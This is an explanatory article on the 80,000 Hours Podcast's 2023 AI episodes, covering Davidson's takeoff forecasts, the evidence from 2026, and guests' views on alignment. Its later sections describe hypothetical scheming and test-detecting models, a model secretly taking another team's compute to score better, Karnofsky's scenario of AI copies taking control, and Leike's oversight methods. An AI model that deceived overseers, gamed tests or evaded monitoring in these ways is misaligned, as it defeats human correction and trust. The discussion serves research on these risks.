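# The 80,000 Hours Podcast on AI, April to September 2023

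## Which AI episodes did the show release, and why so many at once?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a long-form interview show about what its makers regard as the world's most pressing problems. It is made by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the first episode came out in June 2017, with Rob Wiblin as the usual host and Keiran Harris as producer. By 2023 Wiblin, an economist by training and the nonprofit's head of research, was sharing the interviews with Luisa Rodriguez.

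A typical episode is one conversation of about three hours, which 80,000 Hours publishes with a transcript and a page of highlights. Wiblin usually records a short introduction, even when Rodriguez is the interviewer. In two of these introductions, in May and August 2023, he explained why so much of the show was now about AI.

Four terms recur in the AI episodes. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, and in practice it comes from large numbers of specialised chips. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next bit of text, and picks up other skills as it does so. The policy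 researcher Markus Anderljung explains in 80,000 Hours's transcript of his interview that it is hard to foresee which skills a model will pick up.

### The episodes

| Released in 2023 | No. | Guest | Position at the time | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 150 | Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | How quickly AI could transform the world |
| 12 May | 151 | Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | How training might teach AI models to deceive |
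| 19 May | 152 | Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Mostly philosophy, partly AI |
| 9 June | 154 | Rohin Shah | Google DeepMind | The cases for and against alarm |
| 22 June | 155 | Lennart Heim | Centre for the Governance of AI | Governing AI through its chips |
| July | 156 | Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI | Regulating the most capable models |
| July | 157 | Ezra Klein | *The New York Times* | What Washington could do |
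| 31 July | 158 | Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy (on leave) | How AI might take over, and a plan against it |
| 7 August | 159 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | The Superalignment project |
| 23 August | 161 | Michael Webb | Economist | Jobs, incomes and inequality |
| 1 September | 162 | Mustafa Suleyman | DeepMind cofounder with a new AI company | Getting governments and companies to tame AI |

The run of AI episodes began in May with #150. In April, 80,000 Hours (2023) had released #149, a conversation with Tim LeBon about perfectionism. Only two episodes from #150 to #162 had little to do with AI: Elie Hassenfeld on the charity evaluator GiveWell (#153) and Hannah Ritchie on the environment (#160).

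Carlsmith's place in the table is debatable because most of his episode is not about AI. The contents list in Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris (2023), *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, starts with the ethics of rescuing a drowning child, then covers whether we live in a simulation and whether a decision can affect the past.

The other guests vary in how closely they work with the technology. Shah and Leike were doing safety research inside AI companies, and Suleyman was running one. Heim and Anderljung worked on policy at the same research centre. Klein had been writing about AI all year as a columnist. Webb had worked at DeepMind, for the British government and at Stanford. In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), he talks for nearly three and a half hours, mostly about how AI may affect jobs and the economy.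 *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (80,000 Hours, 2023) is the shortest of the late episodes that can be dated, at 59 minutes.

### Why they came together

Wiblin gave the first part of the explanation on 5 May, in his introduction to the Davidson episode. He said it was unfortunate that the show had released only two episodes about AI in six months, but that this was "about to change". He blamed the lag between thinking of an episode and releasing it, since the team has to find the right guest, record the conversation and edit it.

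Slow production doesn't by itself explain why the show released so many AI episodes at once, since a slow show that covers many subjects would keep covering all of them slowly. Wiblin gave a further reason in August, when he introduced Leike. According to 80,000 Hours's transcript of that episode, he, Harris and Rodriguez had realised in March how much important AI news the show had never discussed. They had been working through the backlog since, and it "felt pretty urgent to do".

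The timing of Cotra's interview fits this account. Near the start of the transcript, Wiblin says that he is recording in late March 2023 and should perhaps give the exact day, because major announcements were arriving every week. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in the middle of that month. *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023) came out on 12 May, six or seven weeks after the recording. A decision in March would therefore reach listeners in May, and the show did release eleven AI episodes in the seventeen weeks from then, after two in the previous six months.

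The lag was avoidable, though, since the team could release a long technical interview in under three weeks when it wanted to. Wiblin was still collecting questions for Leike on 18 July, and the interview came out on 7 August. The team seems not to have given AI that kind of priority before March.

The show had covered AI for years, but it had a backlog of recent events to discuss. Leike had first appeared in 2018, and in the Shah interview Wiblin lists about a dozen earlier guests on AI, including Dario Amodei, who later headed the AI company Anthropic. In his introduction to that interview, Wiblin also announced a separate feed of eleven AI interviews for listeners who needed the background, so that new episodes could skip some of it. In Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he tells Shah that guests used to spend about the first hour laying out the problem as they saw it,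 and that from now on he would move sooner to their personal opinions and disagreements.

### Three public events

The episodes came out around the time of three events that brought the risks of AI to a much wider public. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter in which signatories asked AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 5 July OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, using a fifth of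 the compute the company had secured so far.

The recording dates mostly suggest that the podcast's summer episodes were not a response to all this. The Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith episodes came out before the CAIS statement. Shah's came out ten days after it but was probably recorded in spring, perhaps April, because he and Wiblin discuss the pause letter, and Wiblin mentions having listened the day before to a March podcast in which the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed GPT-4 in the role of Jonathan Swift. The episode's written introduction may well allude to the statement, however, since it describes a hypothetical job at a lab whose CEO has voiced a fear that the research could cause human extinction.

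Klein's interview did come after the statement. Wiblin (2023), in *What should I ask Ezra Klein about AI policy proposals?*, told forum readers on 23 June that he would speak to Klein the following week. In 80,000 Hours's transcript, Klein says that attention to AI had fallen over the past couple of months because nothing as striking as GPT-4 had been released, and that people were drifting to other topics. The show was releasing AI episodes at its fastest when Klein saw public interest falling, as one would expect if the show were working through a backlog.

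The Leike interview is the only one that was clearly a response to one of the three events. Wiblin (2023) asked for questions in *I'm interviewing Jan Leike, co-lead of OpenAI's new Superalignment project* on 18 July, thirteen days after OpenAI announced the project, and he put several of them to Leike on air. One listener asked whether Leike expected AGI to arrive in four years. Another asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on making AI more capable by more than its spending on alignment.

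### The funder and the host

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Davidson, was also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. It gave away about $350 million in 2021, to causes that included AI safety. Cotra and Carlsmith worked there too, and Karnofsky had cofounded it, so four of the eleven guests came from the foundation. Wiblin told listeners about the funding when he introduced Cotra and Karnofsky. In Karnofsky's introduction, he also said that Karnofsky's wife was president of Anthropic. Neither he nor Rodriguez mentioned the funding when introducing Davidson.

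None of this shows that the foundation had a say in the guest list. Open Philanthropy employed several of the few people studying the arrival of advanced AI full time in 2023, so a show looking for such people would have invited some of its staff anyway. But the funder, the guests and the hosts largely shared assumptions about which questions mattered, and listeners heard less from people who rejected those questions. They heard the view that talk of extinction is hype that serves a few companies and distracts from harms like biased algorithms mainly second-hand, when Klein described it in answer to a listener.

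In his introduction to the Davidson episode, Wiblin said there was a more than 10% chance that he and his listeners would either die because of the actions of AI systems or live to see humanity unintentionally lose control of its future. He didn't split the figure between the two outcomes, so it is not an estimate of extinction. He also doubted that children born in 2023, or at least their children, would find paying jobs. He called the situation "pretty terrifying", but took some hope from the number of people becoming aware of it.

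The effect shows in the interviews. By the time of Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin was proposing to skip the basic arguments for worry, because people had heard them, and discuss what might help. Karnofsky partly resisted, saying that it's hard to discuss solutions without some agreement about the problem. The guests did not all agree, though. Shah thought nobody had a compelling argument either that AI would be dangerous by default or that it would be safe, and Webb doubted that AI would bring explosive economic growth.

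### After the summer

In the same August introduction, Wiblin asked listeners who were wondering whether this was now "an all AI show" not to unsubscribe. He said that over the next year roughly half the episodes would deal with AI and related topics, and half with unrelated subjects. On 13 September, Rodriguez and Wiblin (2023), in *Who should we interview for The 80,000 Hours Podcast?*, asked the public to suggest guests and topics of any kind.

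For a while the show moved further from AI than he had promised. In 80,000 Hours' episode list on the forum, about a third of the titles from #160 to #195, which run to around August 2024, are recognisably about AI. The others cover subjects such as lead poisoning, air pollution, pregnancy, ageing and the minds of octopuses. Titles are a crude measure, since a conversation about factory farming may well include half an hour on AI, but judging by them, AI doesn't seem to have taken over the show.

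The show came to focus mainly on AI later. Of the 31 titles that follow #219 in the same list, running from mid-2025 into 2026, 24 concern AI. Karnofsky and Cotra are among the returning guests. The show's description now begins, "The most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else." In a post about an interview from June 2026, Reed (2026), a new host, says the podcast aims to help the world "safely navigate the transition to transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did.

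## How quickly did the guests expect AI to overtake people?

Davidson gave the most detailed forecast. He had just drafted a report for Open Philanthropy on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from being partly useful to matching and then surpassing people. His best guess was that AI would go from being able to do a fifth of people's mental work to all of it in about three years, and he spent much of his interview explaining his reasoning to Rodriguez.

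### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson measures the time from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks that people were doing in 2020 to when it can do all of them, which is AGI. Cognitive tasks are those that someone could do remotely. Driving counts, because the hard part is deciding what the car should do, but carrying boxes doesn't. He weights each task by what people earned for it. In the transcript, he supposes that the world's drivers earn $2 trillion a year, or 2% of world output. AI that could do all driving would then have automated 2% of tasks.

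He keeps the weights at their 2020 levels because work gets cheap once machines can do it. For example, nearly everyone farmed around 1500, but farming is now less than 5% of the economy. Weighting tasks by current spending could make it look as if AI had done very little even after it had taken over almost everything.

The definition also covers what AI is able to do, not how much it is used, so AI could pass 20% while most employers were still working the old way. In 2023, Davidson thought GPT-4 might be able to do 10%, either already or within a year, if people made the effort to adapt it.

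Davidson measures the gap between his two points in effective compute, which reflects how hard each AI would be to train. Compute is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as adding two numbers. Some of the biggest language models of the time had taken about 10^24 FLOP to train. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling both quadruples it. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI with 2020 algorithms was 10^36 FLOP, a trillion times what those models had used. He took the figure from a colleague's report, Bio Anchors, but by the time of the interview he thought it was too high, largely because of GPT-4.

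The speed of takeoff depends more directly on what Davidson calls the difficulty gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks than AI that can do 20%. His evidence for a small gap comes from brains. People's brain sizes vary by about 10% either way, with modest differences in test scores, but extending that trend to a brain three or ten times bigger gives very large differences. The difference in ability between people and chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, also suggests a small gap. If AI is similar, a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, which Davidson likens to brain size) could be more than enough to go from 20% of the tasks to 100%. Training it would take about 100 times the compute, since developers also give bigger models more data.

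The evidence for a large gap is that AI may be much better at some tasks than at others. A language model has been trained on countless emails, but factory workers may never have written down how they keep the factory running. Tasks also differ in how reliable AI must be to be useful, since a 99% success rate is enough for drafting emails but not for avoiding crashes while driving. Davidson thought the gap could be as small as 10 or as large as a million, with a median of about 3,000. He admitted that all of this evidence was limited, and an analogy with chimpanzees is weak support for a forecast about software.

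### The arithmetic

Davidson estimated that effective compute for the largest training runs had recently grown 10x a year. At that rate, a 3,000x gap takes about 3.5 years to cross, since 3,000 is roughly 10^3.5.

He expected growth to be faster than that by then, because AI would be helping with the research. AI researchers know their own work best, and they can use a new tool without waiting for customers or regulators. Writing code is also close to what language models already learn to do, and a company that pays an engineer $500,000 a year gains a lot by doubling that engineer's output. He thought that when AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research.

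Davidson uses an economic model to estimate how fast this would happen. If AI does half of the tasks in AI research, the people who used to do them move to the other half, which then gets twice the effort. If AI does 90%, the last tenth gets ten times the effort. Davidson thinks few researchers would leave the field instead, because good ones are in such demand. In the model, chips and algorithms improve two to three times faster than before, averaged over the whole takeoff, and he reckoned that this could raise growth from 10x a year to 30x. At that rate, it takes 2.4 years to close a 3,000-fold gap.

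The 10x figure doesn't quite follow from the trends Davidson cites. Spending on the largest training runs was tripling every year, the price of compute was halving every two and a half years, and algorithms were doubling in efficiency about every 15 months. Multiplied together, these come to about 7x a year. In a note added after the interview, Davidson explained that 10x was the figure for AI as a whole over ten years, and that recent growth for large language models was more like 6x.

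| Difficulty gap | Growth of 7x a year | 10x a year | 30x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 1 year | 0.7 years |
| 3,000 times | 4.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 million times | 7.1 years | 6 years | 4.1 years |

His median of about three years still holds after correcting the discrepancy. Excluding spending, the trends he cites come to 2.3x a year. If AI makes that part go two to three times faster, as in his model, it becomes 5x to 12x a year. With spending still tripling each year, a 3,000-fold gap would take 2.2 to 2.9 years to close.

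He ran the calculation with a range of values for each input, and got a 50% chance that the climb from 20% to 100% would take less than three years. He put the chance that it would take less than one year at 20% to 25%, and the chance that it would take more than ten at about 20%. Going from roughly human level to far beyond it would then probably take less than another year.

### Which assumptions matter most

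The length of the takeoff depends most on the size of the gap. Going from the smallest gap in the table to the largest makes the takeoff six times as long, while raising growth from 7x to 30x shortens it by less than half. The gap is also the input for which Davidson had the weakest evidence.

A takeoff of more than ten years is hard to produce with the model. Even with a gap of a million, growth would have to average less than 4x a year, and with a gap of 3,000 it would have to be close to 2x. Davidson said growth might slow that much if chips reached their physical limits and companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a training run and unable to spend more. Progress in algorithms might then slow as well, if researchers had been relying on ever more compute for their experiments.

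Someone could also reject the premise that more compute and somewhat better algorithms would ever be enough. Davidson called that objection "worse and worse with each passing year", but his model can't test it because he assumes the premise is true. He also assumes that progress is continuous, which Shah also expected. A sudden jump in ability would make takeoff faster than any of these figures.

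Davidson thought takeoff would be faster if AGI came soon, partly because spending could rise quickly. If a training run costing $1 billion produced AI at the 20% level, investors might soon pay for one 10 or 100 times larger. Another reason was that researchers would have had less time to use up the easy improvements in chips and algorithms. He believed that many AI companies expected AGI in the 2020s or early 2030s, and if they were right, he thought takeoff would most likely take one or two years.

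He found it hard to imagine AGI not arriving by 2040. He thought progress would accelerate if AI became either very profitable or good at speeding up AI research, and that one or both were really likely to happen by the end of the decade. He put the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 at about 20%, up from a little over 10% a year earlier. In all these forecasts he assumed that nobody would make a determined effort to slow down, though he hoped people would.

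### Would the economy explode?

Davidson thought AGI would by default bring explosive growth, with the world economy growing about ten times faster than over the past century. Fifty years of technological progress, such as that from the computers of 1970 to a modern laptop, would take five years.

His argument starts from the number of researchers. Tens of millions of people work on new technology today. Soon after AGI there could be the equivalent of billions of top researchers, and if even a tenth of them worked on technology, the effort would be at least ten times larger. He answers the objection that experiments take time by saying that AI would plan each one in detail and keep laboratories busy all night, first by directing people and later with robots. Another objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, since the scientific workforce has grown by 4% or 5% a year for 80 years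 while progress has, if anything, slowed. He replies that an AI workforce could double every year, which in the growth models he has looked at is enough to outweigh even a very steep rise in the difficulty of finding ideas.

Webb agreed that language models would greatly speed up research, but he doubted that the economy would change as quickly, because an invention adds nothing to it until people adopt it. In the interview published by Rodriguez and colleagues, he says that electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users. His best example is the automatic telephone exchange. One existed in 1892, yet the number of human operators in the United States peaked around 1920, and the last worked until about 1980. As a monopoly, AT&T could switch whenever it chose, but replacing the equipment in a rural exchange cost a lot and saved only one salary.

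Rodriguez, speaking for what she called her "inner Tom Davidson", replied that reluctant people eventually retire. Webb answered that AI would have produced another 20 years of inventions by then, and that a new set of people would be reluctant to adopt them. This answer alone doesn't explain why growth would stay slow. If every invention is adopted 20 years late, growth starts 20 years late but is just as fast once it starts. Growth stays slow only if there is a limit on how much change an economy can absorb in a year. Webb argues for such a limit elsewhere in the interview. He says there isn't enough spare money to re-equip every industry at once, and that only part of the economy can be replaced at a time because people still need to eat and travel in the meantime.

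Davidson accepted that adoption would be slow in regulated trades that deal with the public. He expected shorter delays in research, manufacturing and transport, and thought that very capable AI might integrate itself into businesses. He also doubted that countries would hold back for long. He said they could do without nuclear power because they had other sources of energy, but a country that refused AI would soon fall behind its neighbours in wealth and military strength.

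Webb and Davidson disagreed less than the word "sceptical" in the episode's chapter heading suggests. Webb expected the world to be "quite unrecognisable" within decades, and the only possibility he dismissed, as unlikely, was growth of 30% a year continuing indefinitely. He said he could keep proposing bottlenecks and Davidson could keep dismissing them. He also warned that economic statistics would be among the last places to look for an answer, because they show what has already happened. His doubts have little bearing on the three-year takeoff, which concerns what AI can do and depends on adoption mainly inside AI companies, where there are the fewest obstacles to it.

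### Strength in numbers

Speed was also central to Karnofsky's concern. He told Wiblin he wouldn't be that worried if AI spent a decade a little below human level, a decade at it and a decade a little above it, because people could adapt as they went. But he expected AI to go from near-human to very powerful in months or years.

His reason is a feedback loop. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which produced more resources, which fed more people, and growth accelerated. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because people can use money to make more AI. In Wiblin and Harris's transcript, he describes the critical step as a company using its AIs to make AI twice as efficient, which lets it run twice as many. Progress then keeps its pace or speeds up if the doubled workforce can double efficiency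 again in the same time or less, and slows down if each doubling takes longer than the last. Karnofsky didn't claim to know which would happen, but saw "at least a decent chance" of the explosive version.

Karnofsky thought the case for extreme concern didn't depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable people. Many people stop listening when superintelligence comes up, because they doubt that being cleverer gives so much power. Even if AI never got smarter than the most capable humans, it would still differ from them because anyone with the chips could copy it. Enough copies, with values different from ours, would be like a second advanced species and could take control by outnumbering people.

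Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just trained one already has the chips to run many copies. Davidson guessed that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about a million copies of it. His round figures fit this estimate. If a model predicts 10 trillion words during a training run of, say, three months, it processes about 1.3 million words a second, enough for a million copies each producing a word a second. For the first AGI, which would need a much larger training run, he expected 100 million copies.

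A hundred million copies is about one for every 80 people alive, so Karnofsky's argument depends on the number growing. Davidson thought that it soon would, because threefold gains in efficiency are routine at several levels of the software. Four such gains would raise the number to about 8 billion, roughly one for each person on Earth. Karnofsky allowed that early systems near human level might fail to coordinate, or might find it safer to cooperate with people. His argument is about what such a population could do if it turned against us, and does not address whether it would want to. Leike hoped to use the same abundance of AI labour to work on alignment.

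### The evidence by late 2026

Davidson's 20% figure is hard to check. Checking it would require a list of the cognitive tasks people did in 2020, what they earned for each, and a test of AI on all of them. The best-known measurements from 2026 cover other things, though some are more closely related to his figure than others.

One concerns his forecast that AI would automate AI research first. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's research its own model, Claude, was doing. Claude led 26% of the work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives more detail on the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted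 them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude had led under 1% of the work in February. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

This has some bearing on the 20%. Davidson guessed that the share of AI research that AI can do is two to two and a half times the share it can do of the wider economy. If so, 26% of research would correspond to 10% to 13% of the economy. That is only a loose guide, because the figure covers one company, the ratings come from the company's own models, and leading a task under supervision takes less ability than doing it alone. The rise in six months is more striking than the level, and it is the kind of change that Davidson expected shortly before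 a takeoff.

Other evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up the work. According to the *February 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, experienced programmers had been slower with the AI models of early 2025, but newer models seemed to make developers materially faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, describes an experiment in which Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Davidson's forecast that AI would significantly accelerate AI research by the end of the decade has probably come true early.

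It is less clear whether progress as a whole has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its models predict unseen text, before the later training that turns them into assistants. Cotra, the guest of episode 151, now works at METR and helped to analyse the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

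That looks like the acceleration in Davidson's model, but a forum user, gw (2026), gave a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then released the results of two years' research at once. If so, the slow years before contributed as much to the ratio of seven as the fast months since. Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is also partial, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader indexes of AI ability don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's Swedish news item *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

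There is better evidence for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These figures all describe how fast AI is improving and can't be converted into a share of what people earned in 2020, so they don't bear on the 20%.

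The evidence on jobs concerns the use of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI in American payroll records up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

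Webb had described this pattern in 2023 and called it "natural wastage". A firm that automates a job can stop hiring and wait for its staff to leave, so older workers stay and the young go elsewhere. It isn't certain that AI is the cause this time. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for the results in an earlier version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures are not causal estimates, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before AI was widely used.

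Even if AI is the whole cause, the 19% is almost no guide to how close AI is to Davidson's 20%. Employers may be slow to use what AI can already do, as Webb expected, or may cut hiring because of what they think it will do soon. The absence of wider job losses fits Webb's account of slow adoption, but it isn't evidence against a fast takeoff, since Davidson expected AI to be improving at "a blistering pace" by the time it had large effects on the economy.

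## Did the guests think AI could be kept from turning against people?

Karnofsky's huge population of AI copies threatens people only if the copies pursue something that people would try to stop. Three guests discussed at length whether that would happen. Cotra explained how ordinary training could produce such AI by accident, Shah doubted that anyone could say how likely it was, and Leike had a plan to prevent it.

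### How a deceptive model could pass its tests

Cotra compares people who train AI to an orphaned eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company. The child must hire an adult to run it and can judge candidates only by interviews and work trials. 80,000 Hours' *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* sums up the three kinds of model she has in mind. Saints care about what people really want. Sycophants want approval, however they get it. Schemers have their own aims and please people for as long as that serves those aims. Training selects for good performance, and all three would perform about equally well.

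She worried because she expected AI to understand people very well, rather than misunderstand them like a robot that cooks the family cat because there is no ham in the fridge. A model that detects when people are testing it can pass the test whatever its motives are.

Training may even favour dishonest models. Suppose a model writing code has a fixed budget for experiments and secretly charges extra computing to another team. The code turns out better, and a rater who hasn't noticed the theft gives it a higher score. Catching the model some of the time may not help either. If a rater penalises it for cheating on a coding test and it then writes proper code, it may have become honest or just more careful. Some researchers think that missing one lie in 10,000 is enough to favour dishonest models. Others think that if people catch most of a model's lies while it is weak, it will stay honest,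 much as children do. Cotra called the question very unclear and wanted experiments on it.

Later experiments have not settled whether AI can be kept from turning against people. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deception in AI models, the host says in the introduction that researchers had trained models not to scheme, which substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The models were also getting better at noticing when they were being tested, and they schemed less when they noticed. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

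### Shah's middle position

Shah made a more technical version of the same argument. In training, a model acts, a formula called the reward function scores the action, and the developers' software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The formula affects the model only through those adjustments, so two formulas that led to the same adjustments would produce the same model. Nobody could then tell from the training which formula's goal the model was pursuing, if either. A model whose goal is to make paperclips, and which predicts that people would switch it off if they found out, could score as well as one whose goal is to help.

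According to Wiblin and Harris's transcript, Shah found that other researchers often called this argument intriguing, saw no flaw in it and went back to what they were doing. He had some sympathy with them, because theories of how neural networks work have been poor at predicting the results of experiments.

The argument shows that things can go wrong even with a correct reward function, but not how often they will. Shah saw no compelling case for either danger or safety. Any probability between 1% and 50% that misalignment would end badly seemed defensible to him, though he said these numbers felt "particularly made up".

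He also objected to what he saw as a habit on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk, of dismissing any safety technique that a hostile superintelligence could defeat. Developers can apply most techniques from the start of training, when the network's weights are random and it isn't trying to defeat anything. He expected AI's abilities to grow continuously, if very fast, so he thought there would be intermediate systems that could help with alignment research and supervise their successors.

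Shah did not expect anyone to find a technique with a proof that it works. If someone did, and it wasn't incredibly costly, he thought he could get every developer to use it. He expected a mess, with experts still disagreeing and much of the best knowledge unwritten. For example, practitioners would have learned how to phrase instructions to raters, or how to divide their effort between attacking a model to find its weaknesses and examining its internal workings. A company that hadn't asked the right people might then build a dangerous system with a poor method when a better and cheaper one existed. Shah expected most of his own impact to come from giving this kind of advice at DeepMind.

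Wiblin interviewed Shah again on 4 December 2025, when he was head of AGI alignment and safety there. The episode came out in June 2026, according to Play Podcasts. In the show's summary, Wiblin says Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is "plausible but unlikely". Shah's 2023 range already stopped at 50%, so this is less of a change than it may sound.

In 80,000 Hours's transcript of the second interview, Shah adds a direct reply to Cotra. He accepts that developers could easily end up training a model to deceive them, and that this may even be likely. But he expects them to train models on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He argues that a model would naturally learn to cheat for a good score by the end of the week, while taking over the world needs a much longer-term goal. He allows that short-term cheating might develop into something more ambitious, but doesn't think people should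 expect it by default.

Geoffrey Irving called this "a completely wrong argument" when Reed put it to him in June 2026. Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and had just cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence. He said that a plan lasting years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, including writing the plan.

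Shah's claim was mainly about what goals a model trained on short tasks would have, rather than what it would be able to do. Irving's example starts from a model that already has the long-term goal, so it answers a claim about ability instead. Elsewhere in 80,000 Hours's transcript of the interview, Irving comes closer to Shah's point when he asks why a model that cheats in small ways would become good once it discovered that it could do something bigger. Neither of them has evidence from a model that was able to take over, so both are guessing.

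The apparent helpfulness of current models did little to reassure Shah. He had become worried because people would struggle to oversee AI that was smarter than they were, and current AI wasn't yet smart enough to test this. Leike's project was an attempt to prepare for that problem.

### Leike's plan

Developers in 2023 aligned their models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. Leike had helped invent its modern form, and it had worked better than he expected. OpenAI found that people preferred a small model trained this way to an ordinary one about 100 times its size.

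RLHF relies on people being able to tell which answer is better. Leike says it teaches a model to avoid the mistakes people would find, when the aim is for the model to avoid all the mistakes it knows about. Raters who believe something false reward the model for repeating it, and they can't reliably reward it for telling them something it knows and they don't. As models take on work that people can't follow, the gap between what raters reward and what they want will grow.

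Leike had no method for aligning AI vastly smarter than people and suspected that nobody alive could find one. He aimed to align a system about as good at alignment research as the best people doing it. That system would work out how to align the next, slightly more capable model, which would do the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. He expected AI companies to build such a capable system anyway, so his team's job was to make it trustworthy enough for people to rely on its research. The team had already tried to get help from GPT-4, but it "just wasn't that useful".

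*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, from its safety range, the levels of capability it knows how to make safe. To keep AI safe, the frontier must stay below the top of the range all the way to superintelligence. Leike's plan uses each new system to extend the range before the frontier moves again, so a single model that is less trustworthy than it looks could undermine every later step.

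Under **scalable oversight**, people would use AI to help them judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Leike's main example was a large AI-written program that may contain bugs, some of them possibly deliberate. A person can't find them all, but checking a suspected bug is much easier once a second AI has pointed it out. Researchers can measure how well this works by having a model insert bugs and counting how many a person finds with AI help. They can also take two versions of one model, train one to say whether code is buggy, and ask the other to describe every bug it can find. If the first flags a piece of code and the second reports no bugs in it, the model can probably detect a problem that it isn't describing.

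OpenAI had already run a randomised trial of the basic idea with a model from the GPT-3.5 generation. People looked for flaws in summaries of texts, and those given AI-written critiques found 50% more than those without. The result is encouraging but still far from the hard case, because people could check a summary against the original and ignore a bad critique, and nobody had built the critic to mislead.

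Leike wanted separate methods for training a model and for checking it, because a model can learn to pass any test used in its training. He wanted to use interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings to learn what it is computing, mostly for checking. If researchers trained a model until the signs of deception they had found inside it disappeared, it would probably have learned to deceive in a way their tools couldn't detect. If they never used the tools' results in training, finding no signs of deception would be some evidence that the model was honest, provided the tools were good enough to detect deception.

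By 2023, Jan Leike's team at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each of the roughly 300,000 neurons, or basic units, in the much older GPT-2. The team found one that responds to things related to Canada, but most of the explanations were poor. The team also planned to train deceptive models to see whether its checks would catch them. One such model might try to run a harmless piece of code without anyone noticing.

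### The objections

If people don't know how to align AI, they may not recognise a good answer when AI gives them one. Leike replied that it's generally easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one. For example, it's easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one, and easier to tell whether an employee is doing well than to do the job. Similarly, people who couldn't judge the moves in a chess game still know who won at the end.

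These examples support Leike's argument less than they seem to. People soon notice a bad phone's faults, and the phone isn't trying to hide them, whereas a flaw in alignment research might show only once a dangerous system was running. Leike said elsewhere in the interview that people aren't very good at judging research, and that fake results have survived for decades. His argument works best where AI can break the judging into steps that a person can check, as with the bugs, so it depends on scalable oversight succeeding.

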